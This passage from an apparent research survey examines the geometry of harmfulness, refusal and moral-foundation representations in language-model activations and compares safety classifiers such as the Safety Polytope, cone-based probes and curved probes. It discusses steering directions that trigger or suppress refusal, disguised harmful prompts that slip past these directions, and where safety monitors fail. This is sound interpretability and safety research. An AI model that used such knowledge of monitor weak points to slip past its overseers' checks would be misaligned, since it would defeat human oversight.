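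The number of clouds is not a reliable count of the pieces, however. The researchers choose how many clouds to fit, and broad themes tend to split when they fit more. A single long or bent region would also need several clouds.

In tests that edit Gemma's activations to change one fact about a place, the centres of the clouds were enough to control which continent the model assigned to it, with a score of 86%. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out the directions inside the clouds lowered the score from 80% to 39%. The region an activation lies in therefore seems to determine some concepts, while others depend on small differences within a region.

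### Activations as sums of convex pieces

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a theory in which convexity is basic. They developed it on DINOv2, an image model, so applying it to language models is conjectural. Drawing on Gärdenfors, they suggest that an activation combines a few choices, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Each choice has a set of landmark vectors, called archetypes. In their theory, the activation is the sum of weighted averages, one from each set.

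The Minkowski sum of two sets, A ⊕ B, consists of every point a + b with a from A and b from B. For example, the sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one is a filled rectangle. The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is named after this operation.

The main theoretical argument for convexity comes from attention, which language models use. An attention head averages a set of value vectors using nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The model then applies a linear map to each head's output, which keeps the hull convex, and adds the results. Their total lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped hulls, which is also convex.

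This argument holds for a fixed set of value vectors, but the value vectors depend on the input. Two prompts can produce value vectors with different convex hulls, and the union of the hulls over all prompts may not be convex. The argument also doesn't cover what the MLPs add to the activation.

The evidence from images is mixed. Straight lines between two activations quickly moved away from all observed activations, while paths through neighbouring data points stayed close to them. Fel and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis. But a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if either different images use different convex sets, making the whole a union of such sums, or the data are too sparse to fill the set.

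They also reconstructed the activations of single images from about ten archetypes per image, as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. This suggests that the activations within an image form a simple shape, but it is little evidence about the shape of a concept across images. They call the evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's activations do not determine the pieces. A regular hexagon is the sum of three segments, but also of a triangle and the same triangle upside down. A researcher who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether it came from three two-way choices or two three-way choices. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to find out.

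### Decoding points from a concept

A proposed shape for a concept implies predictions about points that no prompt has produced. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They collected activations just before a word such as "Egypt" and used ten methods to fit shapes to them. For every test prompt, they then sampled 30 points from each shape, moved the model's activation part of the way to each point, and let the model answer.

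Another language model judged whether the answer expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the prompt. A diversity score measured how much of the concept the answers covered, so a shape that yielded only dogs would score badly on animals. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for Gemma-3-1B:

| What the points came from | Concept expressed | Overall |
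|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference of means) | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Random cloud around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| One of Shafran and colleagues' Gaussian regions | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Affine subspace (differences between members) | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| No sampling; the prompt asks for the concept | 0.67 | 0.98 |

An affine subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that need not pass through the origin. Much of the subspace's advantage came from its location. A random cloud around the concept's mean, with no information about directions, beat both single-direction methods in this model, though it did much worse in the three larger ones. In larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt generally worked best.

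Points around the mean also led the model to name animals that the researchers had not used to fit the shape, with about 72 such mentions in the answers from the best methods. The region around the mean therefore seems to belong to the concept, at least as measured by the model's behaviour.

The days of the week show why the criterion matters. If they form a circle at this position too, their mean lies in the middle, away from every individual day. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, an affine subspace centred on the mean scored 1.81 for days, slightly better than a curve through the seven days, which scored 1.71. In Gemma-3-27B the curve did better, scoring 1.93 against 1.84 for the best subspace. A model may write about days from activations in the middle of the circle even if prompts don't produce activations there.

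Appapogu and colleagues did not measure convexity. They tuned the spread of the points and the strength of the intervention to get good answers, and they did not check the segments between known members. They also did not test any safety concepts. They mention refusal as an example of a binary concept for which one direction often suffices, but harm has many kinds, so it is more like the concept of an animal.

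### Which representations count as the same

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is incomplete without a statement of which changes to the activations leave the representation the same. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the rest of the model so that its outputs do not change. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were parallel in the original coordinates but are 37° apart in the new ones, so whether they point the same way depends on the choice of coordinates.

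They call the set of permitted changes a group, and also ask that a claim specify the kind of object it is about, the procedure that finds the object, and the property claimed for it. After any permitted change, the procedure must give the correspondingly changed object, and the property must hold or fail as it did before. A claim is stronger if it holds under more changes.

Convexity is not among the properties they classify, but the proof that affine maps preserve it shows where it belongs:

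| Property | Rotating or shifting | Rescaling everything equally | Stretching one axis | Bending without tearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in one piece | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Convexity, linear separability | kept | kept | kept | can change |
| Angles, nearest neighbours | kept | kept | can change | can change |
| Distances, size of a steering vector | kept | can change | can change | can change |

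Convexity is more robust to linear changes of coordinates than most of the evidence that researchers offer for linear representations, such as the angle between two directions. This matters inside attention heads, where multiplying the matrix that produces the queries by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the one that produces the keys to match, leaves every output the same. The change keeps a convex set of keys convex but can alter the angles between keys, and Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are not properties of what the model computes.

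Stretching an axis of the representation space preserves convexity, but it can change the results of procedures that find or measure a region. If people's labels define the harmful region, each activation keeps its label after the stretch. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights can learn a different boundary, because the penalty depends on the coordinates. Stretching can also change the graph score of Tětková and colleagues, but it doesn't change their Euclidean score if the rest of the network compensates for the stretch.

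If we treat two representations as the same whenever an invertible map connects them, even a curved one, we cannot call a region convex. We can say at most that it is in one piece or has no holes. A claim that harmfulness is convex "in language models" therefore needs a reason to exclude curved maps between models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that gives a partial reason. Under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same output probabilities. Two models from different companies do not have the same output probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to them.

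The geometry of a single model may be all that matters to an operator who monitors only that model. Yao and colleagues accept that this geometry is a fact about the trained model, but they ask anyone who generalises from it to show that it recurs when training is repeated from different random starting points.

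## Harmfulness, refusal and moral wrongness as separate concepts in a model

The regions for harmful requests, refused requests and requests about moral wrongs may have different shapes, even at one layer of one model. Some of the best-known evidence about "the harmfulness direction" is about refusal. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction largely governs whether the model refuses. The researchers found each direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, so it was natural to read it as harmfulness. They left its meaning open, noting that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

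A dataset of harmful and harmless requests can't separate harmfulness from refusal if the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, as chat models do. Suppose that harmful content shifts an activation by a vector a, and that an upcoming refusal shifts it by a vector b. If the average activation for harmless requests that the model answers is m, the average for harmful requests that it refuses is m + a + b. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a + b, and more data of the same two kinds wouldn't determine how much of that sum is a. Separating a from b requires harmful requests that the model answers, which average m + a, and harmless requests that it refuses, which average m + b.

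### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues collected such mismatched cases for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the prompt lacked the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's message. This suggested that refusal forms at least partly at those tokens, so they compared the models' representations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the full prompt.

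At each position, Zhao and colleagues took two reference clusters, one of harmful instructions the model refused and one of harmless instructions it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the mismatched cases, meaning harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the mismatched cases grouped by content, so a harmful instruction that the model answered was still closer to the harmful cluster. At the last token of the prompt, the mismatched cases grouped by behaviour, and the same instruction was closer to the harmless cluster. Of the neighbouring positions they checked, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mismatched case by content in all three models.

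The researchers note that the clusters alone allow another explanation. The model may represent harmfulness at both positions, and answer a harmful request because it misclassifies the request at the second. To rule this out, they extracted a direction at each position and tested what each one does. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average representations of harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction's last token. The refusal direction is the difference between its average representations of refused and accepted instructions at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions is about 0.1, so they are about 84° apart, close to a right angle.

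Adding either direction to the activations of harmless instructions makes the model refuse them, so refusals can't tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a question for which "harmful" and "refuse" call for opposite words. After the request they added: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The examples in Zhao and colleagues' slides came out as follows:

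| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it to the cake request should have produced "Certainly". Adding it to the bomb request changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", although the request is no safer. The researchers conclude that the direction triggers words that mean refusal. This is a narrower concept than declining to help, since "No" is a cooperative answer to a yes-or-no question.

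*HARC*, from July 2026, checks whether the two directions differ only because they come from different tokens, by extracting both a second time from the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmfulness directions are close to each other and so are the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four directions largely coincide. A claim that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately therefore holds only for some layers.

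The same experiments show that the harmfulness direction doesn't capture everything that people would label harmful. *HARC* plots prompts by their positions along the two directions. Plainly worded harmful prompts score high on both, and benign prompts score low on both. Harmful prompts that attackers had disguised score high on harmfulness only, high on refusal only, or close to benign prompts on both, depending on the type of disguise. No straight line in this plane can cleanly separate the last type from benign prompts, though other dimensions of the activation might.

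The angle between the two directions also depends on training. *HARC* fine-tunes models so that harmful prompts score high on both directions, which brought the directions closer together in the trained layers. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A monitor that reads this signal may therefore keep working after the model stops refusing.

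Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster it is closer to. On harmful prompts that use persuasion, it classified 75% correctly with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Comparing an activation with two cluster averages gives a flat boundary, whether by straight-line distance or by angle, so a half-space can catch many harmful requests that a dedicated classifier misses.

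Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. This variation is compatible with either a single harmful region or a separate region for each category. Suppose the average harmless request is at (0, 0), the average fraud request at (2, 0) and the average weapons request at (0, 2). The directions for fraud and weapons are then perpendicular, whether the harmful region is the half-space x + y > 1.5 or two small discs around the two harmful averages. Only requests that fall between those averages would distinguish the two cases.

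### Eleven kinds of refusal with one effect

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of prompts. Some concern safety or content policy, such as help with crimes, hate speech and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Others contain prompts that ask for things the model cannot do, treat it as a human being, or are too vague to answer. One category consists of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts in the category.

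The resulting directions differ considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of them is typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of about 53° to 66°), and several pairs are close to perpendicular. The safety and content-policy directions form a group separate from the directions for inability and missing information. Zhao and colleagues found more uniform refusal directions, which is compatible with this result because they compared only categories of risk.

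Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested them on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each. The table gives the percentage of harmful and then of benign prompts that the models refused after the change, for five of the directions:

| Direction from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
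| Help with crimes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since any two interventions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. The directions from requests unrelated to safety needed higher strengths to reach the ceiling, and at lower strengths the direction for incomplete requests did almost nothing in Qwen. But refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together for every direction, so none made the model better at telling the two apart.

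Distinct directions can have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose a model with three-dimensional activations refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 5. The directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5). Adding ten units of either one to an activation at the origin raises the first coordinate to 7.1, so the model refuses. The second and third coordinates don't affect whether it refuses, but they could affect what it writes. Even two perpendicular directions can share a component, because each has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them.

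Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small set of features ranked highly in every category, and a larger set did so in only one or a few. Combining a category's top features gave a direction whose cosine similarity with the category's own direction was about 0.85 to 0.97. The style of refusal also varied, as directions from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it is not a person, while those from incomplete requests produced brief statements of confusion.

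The shared core may not represent harm, however. The researchers used a language model to describe the features, and its descriptions of several shared features were about harm on one dataset and about the model's abilities on another. After the safety direction was removed, models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that they decline for reasons other than safety, which suggests that these refusals have components beyond the shared core.

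The steering results would be expected if the refused region had a single flat boundary crossing the shared component. They also fit a curved boundary, provided that a large enough step along any of the 11 directions crosses it. Steering outwards from harmless prompts shows that the refused region can be reached in many directions, but not whether the segments between the points reached stay inside it.

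### A cone of directions is not a region of activations

A result with the word "cone" in it looks more relevant to convexity than it is. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole families of directions that influence refusal. They looked for perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

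also works as a refusal direction. One of their requirements is that the probability of refusal rises steadily as one adds more of r to an activation. The search draws random directions from the current cone, measures how well they and the bᵢ meet the requirements, and adjusts the bᵢ accordingly. It found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

These cones are convex because the researchers defined them as sets of nonnegative combinations, and they found that the combinations work. Each member of a cone is a change to an activation rather than an activation, so it has no location in activation space, and the cone doesn't show where the harmful or refused activations are. Even a cone attached to a particular point would contain almost no activations, because a five-dimensional cone has no volume in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some safety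 classifiers do use a cone as the region itself, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

The refused region can be nonconvex even when the refusal directions form a convex cone. Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations (x, y) refuses when x > 1 or y > 1. From any activation that it accepts, moving far enough in any direction with nonnegative coordinates leads to refusal, and moving further never reverses it. These directions form a two-dimensional convex cone with basis (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the model refuses at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and complies at their midpoint, (1, 1).

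Every region, whatever its shape, has a convex cone of this kind. A direction is "one-way" if moving any distance along it never takes a point out of the region. If d₁ and d₂ are both one-way, a point in the region can move along d₁ and then along d₂ without leaving, so d₁ + d₂ is also one-way. Any positive multiple of a one-way direction is one-way too, so the one-way directions, together with zero, form a convex cone. A convex cone of refusal directions is therefore not evidence that the refused region is convex, and still less that the harmful region is.

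Real models satisfy the one-way condition only within limits. Wollschläger and colleagues note that very large additions make a model's output degenerate. Partly for this reason, two directions that work separately might fail in combination, so combinations were worth testing.

The same research also makes angles harder to interpret. Wollschläger and colleagues show that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because changing an activation along one can alter how strongly the other appears in later layers. They propose a stricter criterion, under which neither direction may affect the other in this way, and still find several separate refusal directions. A cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions would therefore be weak evidence of two concepts on its own. The results from asking whether a prompt could cause harm are stronger evidence, because the two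 directions pushed the answer in opposite ways.

### Directions for moral foundations

Harm is only one of the considerations people treat as moral. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides these considerations into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Competing accounts hold that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. If a model's activations fit those accounts, one direction might represent all moral wrongs, from cruelty to disloyalty.

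Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations on three models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Each probe distinguishes sentences that involve its foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. In the middle layers of the smallest model, the six probes' directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, or an angle of about 75°. Six directions for nonmoral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, averaged only 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. What they share might be moral or merely emotional, since moral sentences also tend to be more emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would settle this.

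Each probe was trained on only 64 sentences, represented in 2,048 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate so few points in that many dimensions however they are labelled, so fitting the training sentences does not show that a probe generalizes. Every foundation's probe also scored 100% at its best layer on held-out sentences, but with only 16 of these per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

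With so few examples, many hyperplanes fit equally well, so the direction is less certain than the accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on 200 random resamples of the sentence pairs, and from layer 6 onwards the new directions nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals. But every resample came from the same 32 pairs and included about 20 of them. A harder test used short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the directions from those scenarios had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the corresponding originals. That is more than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but the two directions for "care", for example, were about 79° apart. Each foundation had only five scenarios, so noise probably explains some of the difference.

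Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. On average, the plane through the directions of the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction. Planes through two unrelated foundations accounted for 4.4%, and a random direction would give about 0.1%. The foundations' directions therefore make up only a small part of a dilemma's direction. Some of the rest seems to reflect style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the sentences for individual foundations are plain statements.

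When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The foundations therefore don't appear as separate clusters, even though probes can tell them from neutral text. Each probe's direction and threshold define a half-space, and the half-spaces learned from plain statements failed to carry over to dilemmas. The directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time, but the scores had shifted, so for some foundations the old threshold classified barely better than chance.

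In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each foundation from about 200 scenarios and tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts. In all seven models without instruction training, every foundation's direction distinguished its posts from a baseline of ordinary social norms. The researchers conclude that models learn these distinctions from text alone, and that later training strengthens some and weakens others. For example, later training made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

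The separation was modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, with a median of 0.39 for authority, the most distinct foundation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen authority post outscores a randomly chosen baseline post about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Any boundary along such a direction would therefore misclassify many posts. These figures come from the best layer for each model and foundation, so they are somewhat optimistic.

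Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as evidence for several moral dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm. The directions are evidence against models representing only one moral quantity, but they don't rule out a large shared component, which the positive cosines in Reblitz-Richardson's probes suggest. Some of the directions can't show whether a common harm component exists, because Yu and colleagues computed them by subtracting the average of the other moral foundations, which cancels whatever all the foundations share.

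### Which results bear on permissibility

Permissibility depends on the policy that applies. None of these studies kept a request fixed while changing the policy, so none of them measured a region of permissible requests.

The harmfulness results are most informative about permissibility when an operator's policy forbids harmful requests and nothing else. In that case, it is better to read the activation at the last token of the instruction than at the end of the prompt, where a probe is likely to pick up the model's own decision to refuse. Under other policies, harmfulness and permissibility can differ. If a security firm lets its testers request working exploit code, a harmfulness score that is high for every such request is accurate, but the firm can't use it to decide which requests to allow.

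Refusal directions provide information about the rules a model learned in training. The most relevant of Joad and colleagues' categories is unqualified professional advice, because a question about a tax return can be harmless but still not permitted. The direction for this category lies in the same broad group as those for crime and hate speech, which suggests that a model may represent some policy refusals much as it represents refusals of harmful requests. But these are the model's default refusals, and an operator's written rules may differ from them. Models also refuse some requests by mistake, and these mistakes can vary with the task, which is further evidence that the region of refused requests is a poor guide to which requests are permissible.

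The moral-foundation directions bear least on permissibility, and they don't measure wrongness either. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate text with moral content from neutral text, and Yu and colleagues' directions separate one kind of moral concern from another or from social convention. A probe for care could therefore give a high score both to text about a nurse who relieves a patient's pain and to text about one who ignores it. The dilemma probes have the same limitation, because they detect a conflict between care and authority but not which should prevail.

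A direct test could compare the model's average activations on two groups of prompts, using the same subtraction that first produced the refusal direction but with better-matched groups. A researcher would give the model each request twice, once after a policy that allows it and once after a policy that forbids it. Both groups would contain the same requests, so the subtraction would largely cancel the effect of harmful content. The difference would still combine "forbidden" with "about to refuse", and separating those again requires cases where only one applies, such as requests that the policy forbids but the model answers anyway.

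## Whether the harmful side or the safe side is convex

If the boundary between harmful and safe activations is curved, at most one side of it can be convex, and a classifier's designers have to choose which. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) defines safety as meeting every learned constraint, which makes the safe side convex. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) uses cones, which are convex, to enclose clusters of harmful activations, and counts everything outside the cones as safe.

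Each choice has some intuitive support. A list of constraints resembles a checklist policy, under which a text is acceptable if it doesn't help with weapons, doesn't help with fraud, and so on. Cones are closer to Gärdenfors's view of concepts, with a compact region for each kind of harm and "safe" as whatever remains. But both classifiers define their shapes in a space of learned features, so neither guarantees a convex region in activation space.

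### The Safety Polytope

Chen and colleagues call their classifier the Safety Polytope. It passes an activation h through an encoder, which applies a linear map and then ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a list of features z. The safe set contains every z that meets K constraints:

φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k for k = 1, …, K

Each vector φ_k and its threshold ξ_k define a half-space, so the safe set is a polytope with up to K flat faces, or facets. The classifier flags any activation that violates at least one constraint.

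During training, each unsafe example goes to one facet, which has to detect it. Let s_k = φ_k·z − ξ_k be the amount by which an example breaks constraint k, and let m be a safety margin. The main part of the loss then comes to this:

- for a safe example, max(0, m + s₁) + … + max(0, m + s_K);
- for an unsafe example, max(0, m − s_j), where j is its facet.

With two constraints and a margin of 1, a safe example with scores of −3 and −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, because it meets the second constraint too narrowly. An unsafe example with scores of −3 and 2 has a loss of zero if it belongs to the second facet, even though it easily meets the first constraint. Safe examples must therefore satisfy every constraint, while unsafe examples need only violate one.

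On Llama2-7B, the polytope classified 91% of test examples correctly, compared with 97% for a neural network of equal size.

### What the encoder does to convexity

The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the real safe region isn't convex. The polytope is convex only in feature space, and through the encoder, a convex set there can correspond to almost any shape in activation space.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Let the activation be a single number h, and let the encoder compute two features, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), whose sum is |h|. Requiring this sum to be at most 1 defines a half-space in feature space, and so does requiring it to be at least 1. Under the first constraint, the safe activations run from −1 to 1, which is a convex set. Under the second, they form two separate pieces, h ≤ −1 and h ≥ 1, so the safe set is not convex.

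Written in the polytope's form, the first constraint has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (−1, −1). When no constraint has a negative weight, the safe set is convex in activation space too. Each feature has the form max(0, a·h + b), which is a convex function of h, so its value at a point between two activations is never above the weighted average of its values at those activations. A sum of features with nonnegative weights has the same property. If φ_k·z is at most ξ_k at both ends of a segment, it is therefore at most ξ_k all along the segment, so the activations that meet the constraint form a convex set. The safe region is the intersection of K such sets, so it is also convex.

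A negative weight reverses the inequality for its feature, so the proof fails. Chen and colleagues do not restrict the signs of the weights, so their safe region may have several pieces in activation space. Anyone with the trained weights could check the signs, but a negative weight would not prove that the region is nonconvex, because having no negative weights is sufficient for convexity but not necessary.

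Feature space also contains many points that no activation produces. In the example, h = 2 gives the features (2, 0) and h = −2 gives (0, 2), but no activation gives their midpoint, (1, 1), because at least one of the two features is always zero. A convex polytope in feature space includes such points, so its convexity partly concerns combinations of features that never occur. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which uses the same kind of encoder, also notes that the polytope's geometry applies to the features rather than directly to the activations.

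### What the accuracy gap shows about curvature

A polytope with a single facet compares a weighted sum of ReLU features with a threshold, as a neural network with one hidden layer does. Such networks can represent boundaries of almost any shape if they have enough hidden units. Both classifiers are therefore flexible, so the gap between 91% and 97% is weak evidence that the safe region is nonconvex.

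The training procedure could explain the gap instead. Chen and colleagues label every token of an unsafe output as unsafe, so the words "Here is a list of" count as unsafe whenever a harmful list follows. A network trained on those labels has the same problem, but the polytope must also assign each of these tokens to a facet and push it a full margin past that facet. A shortage of facets is less likely. According to Uehara and colleagues, Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 constraints, and accuracy levelled off at around 30 to 40 constraints.

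A better test of convexity would fit a polytope directly to the activations, without the encoder. With enough facets, a polytope can approximate any bounded convex region. If its accuracy levelled off well below that of a curved classifier trained on the same labels with the same loss, the safe side would probably be nonconvex. Repeating the test with the labels swapped would show whether a polytope fits the harmful side better.

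*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models to produce text that classifiers scored as harmless, updating the classifiers as the models changed. A single linear probe and a polytope with an encoder and 16 facets reduced harmful answers by similar amounts, with similar losses in the models' other abilities. A flat boundary can therefore be good enough to guide training, but the experiment didn't measure how accurately such a boundary follows the edge of the harmful region.

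Stronger evidence of curvature comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, who worked with activations averaged over a prompt's tokens and no encoder. Their classifier begins with a linear probe and adds curved terms:

s(h) = b + w·h + Σ_r λ_r (u_r·h)² + higher powers

Each u_r is a direction learned from the data, λ_r is its weight, and a positive score means harmful. The researchers trained the linear part first and then froze it, so any improvement must come from the later terms. They trained on about 87,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, many written to deceive safety systems, and tested four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. For particular categories of harm, the curved terms raised accuracy over the linear probe by up to 10% in some models. The classifier also matched or beat neural networks of the same size. Since 10% is the largest gain,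 the boundary may be close to flat for many other categories.

The signs of the λ_r could show which side is convex, though this improvement doesn't. If the classifier stops at the squared terms and every λ_r is zero or negative, the score is concave, so the activations it labels harmful form a convex region. If every λ_r is zero or positive, the safe region is convex instead. With mixed signs, neither side is guaranteed to be convex.

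### Facets and kinds of harm

Chen and colleagues trained the polytope without labels for the kind of harm in each example, yet individual facets came to detect different kinds. Part of the training procedure spreads unsafe examples over the facets so that no single facet detects them all. But this part doesn't use the harm categories, so the match between facets and categories must come from how the model arranges its activations. Different kinds of harm therefore seem to lie in different directions from safe text.

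Specialised facets do not imply separate harmful regions. If the safe region is a square, activations about fraud might lie to its right and those about weapons above it, each beyond a different facet. The area outside the square is nonconvex but connected.

The number of facets also doesn't measure how many kinds of harm there are. Uehara and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each category, starting from random directions, and found that the best number of constraints varied between 4 and 25. For discrimination and violence, the extra facets mostly duplicated existing ones. Adding constraints didn't change accuracy, and each unsafe example violated more of them.

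In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, including racial hatred, employment scams and weapons. They took the highest of the 55 scores as the combined score, which makes the safe side a polytope again, this time without an encoder.

However, this polytope is nearly a half-space. In all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors are equally long, a typical one is about 13° from the shared direction. Half-spaces that face the same way are nested, so their union is the largest of them, and both sides of its boundary are convex. If the result holds generally, a flat boundary is a good approximation, so it hardly matters whether the harmful side or the safe side is taken to be convex.

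There are reasons to doubt that it does. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The shared direction may partly reflect differences in style between the two collections. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left, the new probes were also highly accurate, as expected with so few prompts in thousands of dimensions. The original probes averaged 90% on held-out data from the same collections but 65% on other datasets. The directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal were also much further apart.

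### Enclosing harm in cones

Uehara and colleagues replace each flat constraint with a cone. A cone has an axis u of length one, a tip at ξu and an angle α, called its aperture. A point z counts as harmful if the line from the tip to z is within α of the axis, or in symbols

u·(z − ξu) > |z − ξu| cos α

When α is 90°, the cosine is zero and the condition becomes u·z > ξ, which defines a half-space. The polytope is therefore the limiting case of this model in which every cone is a half-space.

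With narrower cones, both sides can be nonconvex. Suppose a cone in the plane has its tip at (1, 0), points right and has an aperture of 45°, so that a point is harmful when |y| < x − 1. The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are safe, but their midpoint (3, 0) is harmful, so the safe side is nonconvex. If a second cone has its tip at (0, 1) and points upwards, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both harmful, but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) is outside both cones, so the harmful side is nonconvex too.

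| Model | Safe side in feature space | Harmful side in feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope | convex | usually nonconvex |
| One cone narrower than 90° | nonconvex | convex |
| Several such cones | usually nonconvex | made of convex pieces, but usually nonconvex |

Only a single cone makes the whole harmful side convex, and only in feature space. In the one-dimensional example with the features ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), a wide cone that points equally along both features flags large positive and large negative values of h, but not those in between. Nonnegative weights don't prevent this split, because they guarantee only that the safe side is convex.

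### Two planes for each kind of harm

Uehara and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled with 14 categories of harm. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so the resulting regions describe harmful exchanges rather than harmful requests. For each category, they grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and used one constraint per cluster. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

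This method chose two flat constraints for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, and the classifiers for those 12 scored between 95% and 99%. It chose three constraints for nonviolent unethical behaviour, and the researchers report no result for sexual content. They take this as suggestive evidence that the boundary of each category has a simple linear description in feature space.

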